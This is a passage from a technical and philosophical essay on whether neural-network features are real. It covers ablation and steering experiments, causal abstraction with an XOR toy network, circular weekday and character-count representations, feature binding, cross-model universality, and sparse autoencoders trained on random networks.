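- **Necessity:** they removed the part that the three vectors explain and kept the average and the unexplained remainder. If the task depends on the three properties, the model should do about as badly as it does with the average alone.

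They scored necessity with a formula in which D is the average difference in log-probability between the two names:

necessity = 1 − |D(vectors removed) − D(average only)| / |D(normal) − D(average only)|

Suppose D is normally 3.3, falls to 0.1 with the average alone, and falls to 0.5 when researchers remove the vectors. The score is then 1 − (0.5 − 0.1)/(3.3 − 0.1), or about 0.88. A lower score would mean that the remainder still helped the model choose the name.

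Makelov and colleagues report that their vectors were sufficient and necessary. The researchers could also change which name the model preferred by subtracting one name's vector and adding another's. Some SAEs trained on sentences of this type allowed similar edits.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 uses something close to these three properties. However, the researchers chose them because an earlier study had found them important, and they call this choice crucial. Other sets of properties did no better. A more flexible set approximated the same vectors after something like a change of variables, which suggests that the network limits which descriptions work. But a change of variables also turns the strengths of "car" and "cat" into their sum and difference, so the experiment does not show which set of variables the network uses.

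### A steering experiment

Unlike ablation, which removes information, steering adds it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes an example of steering from the study of Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model answered "1. Walk." After the researchers set a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its normal maximum, it answered "1. Walk across the bridge".

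The model answered as though there were a bridge on the way, which fits the latent's label. The label was based only on the texts that activated the latent, so the latent's effect on the output was a separate test of the label. But the experiment set the latent to five times its maximum on ordinary text, and later layers may respond differently to normal values.

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce these results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Basic steering worked, but the effects were sensitive to the layer, the strength of the change and the context. The researchers also had trouble distinguishing latents with similar themes. Sensitivity to strength is not surprising, since a real feature could work only within a limited range of strengths, but sensitivity to context is harder to reconcile with the view that a latent has one fixed role. Because the experiment used a different model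 and different SAEs, it does not show that the latents in Claude were equally unreliable.

Ronge and colleagues use Freiesleben's test of representation, which requires that part of a model be active when a concept is present and that changing this part alter the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network cannot add without it. This test alone is too permissive, because a whole layer could pass it. Harding's requirement that the change leave other properties intact would exclude the layer, since removing it would damage much more than addition.

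### Changes that work through an unused pathway

An intervention can have the expected effect through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Suppose part of an activation consists of two numbers, p and q. The value of p is 1 on French text and −1 on English text, but later layers do not use it. The value of q is 0 on all ordinary text, but raising it would make later layers produce French. The network normally determines its output language through some other pathway.

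A researcher now tests the direction (0.71, 0.71), which points equally along p and q. French text has the activation (1, 0) and English text has (−1, 0), so their values along this direction are 0.71 and −0.71. The researcher changes the English activation's value along this direction to the French one, which adds (1, 1) and produces (0, 1). Because q is now 1, the model writes French.

The direction seems to represent French because it carries information about the language and changing it has the predicted effect. But the information is all in p and the effect is all due to q, so swapping either number alone between French and English text would do nothing.

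Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described this problem in 2024 and called it an interpretability illusion. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues list it among several criticisms of causal methods and note that Wu and colleagues have published counterarguments. In the example, a researcher could expose the illusion by testing p and q separately, or by noticing that no ordinary text produces the activation (0, 1). A realist therefore has to define a feature by its role in the network's normal operation. The effects of changing the feature are evidence about that role, but they can mislead.

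### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a whole algorithm instead of a single direction. A researcher proposes an algorithm with a few variables and a mapping from each variable to the part of the activations that holds it. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs and copies the part that holds one variable from the second run into the first. Making the same swap in the algorithm predicts the network's output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which this prediction is correct.

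A very small network shows how this works. It has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and should answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function XOR. The network first computes two numbers:

h₁ = A + B

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

It then answers 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
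| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

According to one account, the network follows an algorithm in which h₁ records whether at least one input is 1, h₂ records whether both are, and the last step combines them. We can test this by running the network with both inputs at 0 and copying in h₁ = 2 from the run with both at 1. The last step computes 2 − 0 = 2, so the network's answer is 1. The algorithm gives the same answer, because "at least one" is now true and "both" is still false. The network and the algorithm also agree on every other swap.

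According to a second account, the combination h₁ − 2h₂ holds the answer, and the last step only copies it. If we set this combination to its value on another input and keep h₂ fixed, the network gives the answer for that other input, as predicted. Every swap is consistent with this account too.

The two accounts disagree about whether the network has computed the answer before its last step, and the network's structure gives a reason for each. The network applies the ReLU to produce h₂ separately, which favours treating h₁ and h₂ as the variables. But the last step uses only h₁ − 2h₂, which favours treating that combination as the variable. A unit's causal role includes both how the network produces it and how the network uses it, and here those two criteria favour different units.

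### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues searched systematically for conflicts like this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to test every candidate explanation of certain types. Their example for XOR had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. That makes 18 connections, so there are only 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which to keep.

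They tested two common strategies. One finds a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour and then interprets the neurons in it. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its variables under swaps. Neither strategy gave a unique answer:

- Several parts of the network computed the function perfectly without the rest.
- The neurons in a single part had several valid interpretations as logic gates.
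- More than one algorithm matched the network on every swap.
- The same algorithm matched several different sets of neurons.

The researchers tested only two algorithms for XOR, and the network perfectly matched both, each in more than one place. These results are harder to reconcile than a coarse and a fine description of the same network, because the researchers had fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification.

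A realist can dispute some of the conflicts. A network might do the same calculation in two places, and an algorithm that fits both would then have two real locations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are only 16 ordered pairs to use for swaps. A richer task would allow many more tests and might rule out some explanations, but a larger network would also have many more candidates. The results show that more than one explanation can pass these tests, but not how many would pass in a language model.

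Méloux and colleagues do not conclude that such explanations are useless. They suggest that researchers could adopt stricter criteria, combine several kinds of evidence, or require only that an explanation help predict or control the network.

### The result for unrestricted mappings

In the XOR example, every variable was a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂. Most research on causal abstraction uses such linear mappings, but the definition does not require them. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, a network can match any algorithm for its task perfectly. The proof assumes the following:

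- **Countable inputs:** one could list the possible inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
- **No lost information:** different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- **Reachable outputs:** at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- **Matching order:** the network's neurons can be divided up so that they fit the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
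- **Correct answers:** the network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers swaps that use values produced by actual inputs, the kind that researchers use in practice. Roughly, the theorem holds because each activation identifies the input that produced it. A complex enough mapping can therefore act as a lookup table. It identifies the inputs involved in a swap, computes the algorithm's output, and selects an activation that makes the network produce that output. Because the mapping itself computes the answer, we learn almost nothing about the network from the match. This is a more precise version of Putnam's argument that a rock implements any simple program.

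The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly loses no information about its input if we ignore rounding. The assumption about reachable outputs can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but finding one could still be impractical. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings on the Pythia models, using sentences about two people like those in the ablation experiment. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. Their most flexible mappings reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The researchers also found matches in the two smallest models, which never learned the task, although training the models made these matches less accurate.

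The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear mapping was almost perfect both before and after this point. The accuracy of a linear mapping rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

### Restricting the mapping

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, which has some basis in the network because later layers read activations through weighted sums. Harding similarly wants classifiers to stand in plausibly for how the rest of the network reads an activation, and she provisionally suggests that they be linear and small. But a linear mapping will miss any variables that a network stores nonlinearly, and allowing only linear mappings would assume part of what the linear representation hypothesis claims. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to count the close match between the linear mapping's performance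 and the model's as support for the hypothesis, but they cannot justify this formally. The mapping sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

Another reply is to require the mapping to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on sentences whose names had not appeared in its training data, its accuracy was low, which suggests it had memorized facts about particular names. But other trained mappings worked well on new data of the same kind as their training data, so the result depends on how different the new inputs are. Whether a mapping works on a given set of inputs is a fact about the mapping and the network, but someone has to choose the set.

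Researchers could also prefer simple mappings and accept some loss of accuracy, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance simplicity against accuracy. Earlier researchers had the same problem with classifiers, since a complicated classifier can learn a task that the network has not learned. They never agreed on a general solution. One remedy was to give each word a random label and reject any type of classifier that could learn the labels, because it could do so only by memorizing them.

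| Restriction | What depends on the network | What the researcher chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mappings only | Whether a weighted sum recovers the variable | Whether to consider variables stored in other ways |
| Success on new inputs | Whether the mapping still works | Which new inputs to use |
| Simplicity | How accurate a mapping of a given complexity can be | How to measure complexity and how much accuracy to give up |

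A comparison with an untrained network requires fewer choices. The eight-layer mapping scored as well before training as afterwards, so its score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. The linear mapping's score improved as the model learned the task, which is better evidence that training produced it. Someone still has to choose the mapping, but this comparison can show that a choice was too permissive.

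Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test requires an explanation to match the activations at every layer. The algorithm for the order of names would fail, because one yes-or-no variable cannot determine a whole activation. But most useful explanations would also fail, because they describe only part of an activation.

These restrictions rule out many explanations that an unrestricted mapping would allow, but more than one can remain. Both accounts of the XOR network use linear mappings and work on every possible input, and neither is obviously simpler.

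### What causal evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues connect the strength of a claim to the type of evidence behind it, using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They use a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier predicts refusal from a layer's activations | The information is readable there | The layer represents or computes refusal |
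| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal in the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism of refusal, or the effect extends to new ways of tricking the model |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt that it answered | The change would have worked in that case | It would work on other prompts |

They place the usual evidence for SAE latents at the first level. A good reconstruction shows that the dictionary describes the activations sparsely, and a good label predicts when a latent will be active. Neither shows that the latent has a causal role, and automatic labels can score well even on random structure. Ablation and steering provide evidence at the second level, which shows that a latent can affect behaviour but not that it is a unique unit.

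Joshi and colleagues consider claims at the third level largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a specific change to a specific activation. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt and change only that activation, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient a different treatment on the same day. Showing that the change altered one concept and nothing else is harder, and Harding's test for use has the same difficulty.

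They also argue that evidence usually identifies a group of explanations that fit equally well. The available tests determine which explanations are in the group. For example, a magnetized iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. A realist can accept this, since the filings were already different before anyone tested them with a magnet.

The XOR network has no such hidden difference. We know all of its weights, and the result of every possible swap fits both accounts, so no further experiment of this kind could show that one is better. A realist could say that both accounts correctly describe the same thing, and that the real unit is the plane containing h₁ and h₂ rather than any single direction in it.

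## Must a feature be a single direction?

If a plane can be a unit, as the XOR network suggests, a realist needs a rule for when a plane holds one feature and when it holds two. The usual test case is the days of the week. In several language models, the activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order. We could count this as one two-dimensional feature, two directions or seven points.

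Two directions is the least convincing answer because any two perpendicular axes describe the circle equally well. If one axis runs through Monday, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value on it. The choice is therefore mainly between one feature and seven.

### When a plane is one feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave the test for reducible features on which Bereska and Gavves build. In its exact form, a feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that its coordinates split into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

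- **Independence:** knowing a tells us nothing about b, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- **Mixture:** on some share of inputs, b is constant and only a can vary, and the remaining inputs do not overlap with these.

A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into independent coordinates or shows it to be a mixture. The latitude and longitude of a place are an example of independent coordinates, and a dog's breed is an example of a mixture, with a separate direction for each breed. A circle with activations all the way round it is irreducible. Its coordinates are not independent, because knowing one narrows the other to at most two values, and it is not a mixture, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

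Applied strictly, the rule gives some odd answers. Most towns near 150° east are in the southern hemisphere and most near 10° east are in the northern, so latitude and longitude are not independent after all. Seven exact points on a circle, one for each day of the week, are instead a mixture, because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains only those two days.

Real activations are never this exact, so Engels and colleagues measured how closely a feature meets each condition. They sorted the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by how irreducible they seemed. The clusters for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 30. However, a ranking does not provide a cutoff between reducible and irreducible features, and the researchers concede that their measures give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility.

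### Whether models compute with the circle

The definition is purely statistical, so Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", which the models completed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. They then moved the activation for one day to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

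This is good evidence that the model uses the plane to identify the day mentioned in the prompt. The researchers made the stronger claim that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. That would fit a model that adds two days by moving two places round the circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked which month is six months after August, it instead computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The researchers copied part of the activation from the middle of this computation into an ordinary addition problem, and the model tended to output 14. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 led to different numbers, even though the answer to both is March. Across the month questions, the model output the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high, and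 it never output a month.

The model therefore uses the calendar circle to represent the month in the question, and a similar circle appears for the answer in later layers. The addition in between relies instead on other circles, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers and which the model also uses for ordinary sums. A realist can still say that this model has two-dimensional units, but they are not the ones you would infer from the calendar circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that require addition.

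### A ring or seven spokes

If the circle is a single continuous feature, the points between two days should mean something. Engels and colleagues had some evidence for this, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in three models and reported detailed results for Llama 3.1 8B:

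- **Time of day:** stating the hour moved a day by at most about 6 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by about a minute, whereas an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.
- **Uncertainty:** for sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre.
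- **Ordinary text:** the activations formed seven clusters, once the researchers had subtracted the effect that the preceding words had on all seven days alike.

The model's later activations also changed little when the researchers moved an early activation around near one day, but changed quickly when they moved it between two days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave like seven discrete states. The uncertainty result even suggests that each day has its own ordinary direction, with a strength, and that the seven directions overlap in one plane as the five did in the toy network's pentagon. If so, the days are seven features in superposition.

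The evidence is strong for weekdays, but we can infer little from it about other circles. There are only seven days, so we might expect seven states, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous properties such as colour for future work. They also note that the pattern of slow and fast changes comes partly from the model's tendency to predict the names of the days.

### How many latents a circle needs

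When a property varies continuously, the number of latents is an even poorer guide to the number of features. An SAE's reconstruction stays within a flat region while the same few latents are active, so the SAE can follow a curve only by switching from one group of latents to the next. Nelson and colleagues describe the result as a set of flat patches that approximate a curved surface.

An SAE can approximate a circle of radius 1 that lies far from the origin with N latents pointing at evenly spaced points on the circle. Between neighboring points, the SAE blends the two nearest latents and its reconstruction follows an almost straight line, so the whole reconstruction is close to a polygon with N sides. The gap between the reconstruction and the circle is largest at the middle of each side, where it is 1 − cos(180°/N).

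| Largest error allowed | Patches needed | Error with that many | Error with one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.099 | 0.134 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 0.0093 | 0.0102 |

The circle is the same in both rows, so neither 7 nor 23 is the number of things in it. But 7 also happens to be the number of days in a week, so someone who found seven latents around a circle could not tell from the number alone whether they were seven states or seven patches.

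The answer also depends on where the circle is centred and how many latents can be active at once. If the circle is centred on the origin, three latents can reproduce it exactly with two active at a time. If only one can be active, the SAE needs 32 latents for an error of 0.1 and 315 for an error of 0.01.

### Curved representations in language models

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a model that uses a curve. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or a similar shape with more dimensions.) The study examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens instead of letters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line already contains.

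The researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. Ten latents covered the curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, usually with two active at a time. Within these six dimensions, the researchers replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, and this changed whether the model started a new line.

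The shape also helps the model detect when a line is nearly full. Some of its attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, slightly offset, with a similar curve for the line's width. The two match most closely when the line is nearly full. With a single direction for each quantity, the same operation would only multiply the two numbers, and the result would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line.

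We could describe this representation as one curve, six dimensions, ten latents or 150 counts. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object, but they think an explanation that uses only the latents is needlessly complicated. They also found the same latents in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split according to the width of the line. So in practice, the number of latents may vary less than in the circle example.

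Making a model's geometry neater does not by itself make the model better at its task. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a model trained to represent character counts along an idealized helix. Its activations fitted the helix better than those of a model trained on line breaking (R² of 0.93 against 0.73), but its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for the other model. The second model's smaller error is not surprising, since it was trained on the task itself.

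*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines several such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, including those for temperatures, colours and years. SAEs of five designs needed many more latents to represent a shape than the shape had dimensions, and the latents overlapped. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. The researchers point out that different sets of latents can cover the same shape equally well, which could explain why SAEs trained with different random seeds disagree. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test how much of the disagreement it accounts for.

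### Which features belong together

Even a complete list of directions and shapes would not show which features belong together. If an activation is only the sum of its feature directions, a picture of a red square and a blue circle produces the same activation as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys binding methods, which record how features are grouped and what role each one plays.

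One method is to give each object its own slot. If x is the sum of the first object's features and y is the sum of the second's, the network can store

r = Ax + By

where A and B are two different matrices. The first picture becomes A(red + square) + B(blue + circle), and the second becomes A(blue + square) + B(red + circle), which is a different activation.

This makes features harder to count. An SAE trained on such activations would probably learn one direction for red in the first slot and another for red in the second, so four properties would produce eight latents. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo features". Each echo could affect the output differently, so the direction that best detects toxic text might not be the best one for making the model less toxic. They present this as a possibility, and how often real networks work this way is an open question.

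A network could also attach a shared tag to the features that belong together, as in the binding subspace that Feng and colleagues found. The tag has no meaning of its own, so a search for meaningful directions could miss it.

A sparsity penalty favours composed latents, such as "red square". These would solve the problem for simple scenes, because a list with "red square" and "blue circle" is unambiguous. But this requires a latent for every combination. A dictionary would need 999,000 latents to record which of 1,000 kinds of animal is perched on which other kind.

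### Whether a wider definition passes the tests

A realist can accept most of this and widen the definition of a feature. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as the sum of a few points, each lying on a different shape from a long list. An ordinary, single-direction feature is the special case where the shape is a straight line from the origin. They want researchers to treat these shapes as the basic units of interpretability. The definition needs some limit, because the set of all a layer's activations is also a shape, and we would learn nothing by counting that whole set as the layer's one feature.

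The wider definition makes it easier to tell when two SAEs have found the same feature. If they divide a circle into different patches, their latents differ but can still span the same plane. The definition also fits the finding that some training runs recover the same subspaces with different directions inside them. But a shared plane is not always enough to show that two features are the same, because the ring and the seven spokes lie in the same plane.

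The number of features remains uncertain. Irreducibility gives a definite count only once someone decides how much dependence between two coordinates makes them a single feature, and whether red in two slots counts once or twice. A realist could settle the second question by checking how later layers treat red, and count it once if they treat it the same way in both slots.

Whether the wider definition passes the independence test depends on the case. For weekdays, a researcher who draws a smooth curve through the seven averages chooses the points between them, and the model seems not to use those points. For character counts, the model's attention heads rotate the curve, so the argument for treating it as one unit rests on what the model does, not on how anyone describes it.

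## Do features recur across networks, or reflect the data?

A realist can also compare networks. If several networks trained by different people develop the same features, researchers probably did not invent those features. Elhage and colleagues use this idea in their preferred definition, under which a property is a feature only if large enough networks reliably represent it. Researchers call the claim that features recur across networks universality, and Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability.

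But separately trained networks might also have similar features because they share training data or a design. Agreement about which stars belong together can have different causes too. Many cultures treated the Pleiades as one group, and astronomers later confirmed that they form a cluster. Many cultures also grouped the four main stars of the Southern Cross because they look close together from Earth, although one is about 90 light years away and the other three about 300.

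### Matching latents between models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a modest form of universality. They did not expect SAEs for two models to have the same latents. Their hypothesis was that the latents have a similar arrangement, so that something like a rotation would line up one set with the other. For example, latents for "king" and "queen" might be neighbours in both models even if they point in different directions in each. The test had five steps:

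1. Run the same text through both models and record when each latent is active.
2. Pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity correlates with it most strongly.
3. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with none of their top five tokens in common, and cases where several latents have the same partner.
4. Compare the arrangement of the decoder directions in the two SAEs.
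5. Repeat the comparison with random pairs.

They measured similarity in two ways. SVCCA drops low-variance dimensions from each space, then measures how well weighted sums of the remaining coordinates correlate between the two spaces. RSA lists the distances between every pair of latents in each SAE and correlates the two lists. Both give 1 for a perfect match.

Between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was lower, at 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. Middle layers generally matched best, and the first layer of each model matched no layer of the other. Groups of latents with related meanings also matched. In two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 for random pairs. Random pairs score higher when the group is small, and they scored 0.05 for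 a group of 228 latents for time. But in two Gemma models, the latents for countries did not match significantly better than random pairs.

This is good evidence that the dictionaries share some structure, but the evidence covers only part of each dictionary. The third step typically left about 20 per cent of the pairs, and only 7 per cent in a comparison of two Llama models. Lan and colleagues conclude that many latents have counterparts but a notable fraction do not, much as with SAEs trained on a single network.

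The models were also closely related. Each pair had to split text into the same tokens, and the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order. The third step kept only latents that respond to some of the same words. Any model that learns which words occur in similar contexts will probably put the months near each other, so the shared arrangement may largely reflect the vocabulary.

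### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made a much larger claim in 2024, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even if one model processes images and another processes text. The name refers to Plato's comparison of what we perceive to shadows cast by a deeper reality. Similarly, a photograph of a dog and a sentence describing it both come from the same scene, so a model that predicts either one well may have to represent that scene.

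One way to test this is to count shared neighbours. Suppose we have 1,001 photographs with captions. For each photograph, we find the ten others that an image model represents most similarly, and we do the same for its caption in a language model. If four of the ten match on average, the score is 0.4. Two unrelated models would score 10/1,000, or 0.01.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger models can appear more alike than they are. First, many similarity measures give unrelated models a positive score, and this score rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best score tends to be higher by chance in deeper models.

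To correct for both, they shuffled how inputs were matched between the two models and repeated the calculation, including the search for the best pair. They counted only scores above what shuffling typically produced. The trend towards greater similarity then largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) lists SVCCA among these measures. Lan and colleagues' comparison already used random pairs as a baseline, so this result does not undermine it.

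After the correction, networks still shared neighbours, even between images and text, but the distances to those neighbours did not agree. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers could have removed the wider trend, so they consider the question open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. The dispute is mostly about how much structure models share.

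### Convergence on the world or on the data

Huh and colleagues infer from this convergence that the models are approaching a single underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to that inference and suggests, more modestly, that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. That structure depends partly on people. Photographs mostly show things of a size that people notice, from angles that people choose, and captions mention what people care about. An image model and a language model can therefore both reflect a human viewpoint even if they were trained on entirely different data.

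Similarity between networks can also come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using CKA, another similarity measure, on which 1 is a perfect match. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training made the models less alike by this measure. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data statistics. The untrained models' result shows that a high score does not require learning. But trained models may still share some of what they learned, because they could resemble each other in different respects from untrained ones, and this would not be visible in a single score.

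A realist about features can accept that they reflect human data, since the researcher who interprets a network did not usually choose that data. The objection only blocks the further inference that networks have found the natural divisions of the world. The realist would have a more serious problem if the latents did not depend at all on what the network had learned.

### SAEs trained on random networks

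Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on networks that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the normal trained model
- the model before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers on a similar scale
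- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice

To score a latent, a language model wrote a label for it from texts that activated it, then used the label to judge whether the latent was active on the tokens marked in other examples. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

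The control scored near chance. The random networks scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, and at the largest model size the trained and random scores overlapped. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction also differed little between them in many cases. Lan and colleagues found the same in Pythia 70M, where SAEs explained on average 75 per cent of the variance in the trained model and 71 per cent in a randomized one.

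A simple calculation shows how a random network can have interpretable latents. Suppose the input is a sparse sum, x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, in which each w stands for a word or some other property of the text. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix M produces

Mx = a₁(Mw₁) + a₂(Mw₂) + …

The strengths stay the same when the directions change, so the result is just as sparse and an SAE may be able to recover the words from it. In one untrained network, for example, a latent responded to the word "trainers". Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their input sparser, but they do not determine which effect matters more.

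The "trainers" latent corresponds to something in the activations, but the network did not learn it. A good score therefore cannot show that a latent reflects what a network learned. Suppose 80 per cent of latents that reflect learning pass a test, and 75 per cent of those that do not also pass. Passing then raises the odds that a latent reflects learning by a factor of only 80/75, or about 1.07. This also weakens the no-miracles argument when its evidence is that labels predict activity well, because labels can do that even when the network has learned nothing.

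Heap and colleagues conclude that average interpretability scores cannot show whether SAEs find learned features in trained models. They do not claim that SAEs fail to find them.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained networks and randomized parts of the SAEs instead. Their main tests were on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE. They trained some SAEs normally and restricted others in one of three ways: fixing the decoder directions at random values, fixing the encoder at random values, or requiring each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point during training.

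Interpretability hardly changed under the loosest restriction, which kept the SAE's directions near random ones. A language model that used a latent's label to predict which texts activated the latent was right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a normal SAE. In some settings, the best single latent for a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment, classified texts with 70 per cent accuracy whether the directions were learned or fixed at random. With so many latents, some will match a concept by chance.

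In the third test, causal editing, the researchers tried to change one fact about a subject without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The table gives these scores alongside the share of variance explained. The two columns come from different SAE designs, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| SAE | Variance explained | Causal editing |
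|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

Their strongest results are less damaging than they may seem, because the SAEs that came closest to normal ones could still learn a lot. Suppose a latent starts at a random direction u, and the network has a feature along a perpendicular direction t. The latent can move to 0.8u + 0.6t, which keeps a similarity of 0.8 with u and has a similarity of 0.6 with t. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The latent would count as a counterpart of the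 feature under the threshold of 0.4 that Leask and colleagues used for this model. When the directions were completely random, both scores in the table fell considerably. Even those SAEs had a trained encoder, so none of the three restrictions removes all learning.

### What training adds

If training matters, latents from trained and random networks should differ in some way that the average scores don't capture. Heap and colleagues expected latents from trained networks to be more abstract. As a rough measure, they calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is higher when the activity is spread more widely. The entropy is 0 bits for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight.

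In the trained models, entropy rose from earlier to later layers, while in the random networks, latents mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth. High entropy alone does not show abstraction, because latents in the control, which received noise, also had consistently high entropy. In the random networks, labels usually became less accurate as entropy increased, but some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and an accurate label. This combination is the experiment's best sign that training adds something, though Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

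Earlier studies had also found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be as rare as the word "serendipitous". If so, less of what a random network passes on from its input looks like a concept, and chess is better for studying what training contributes.

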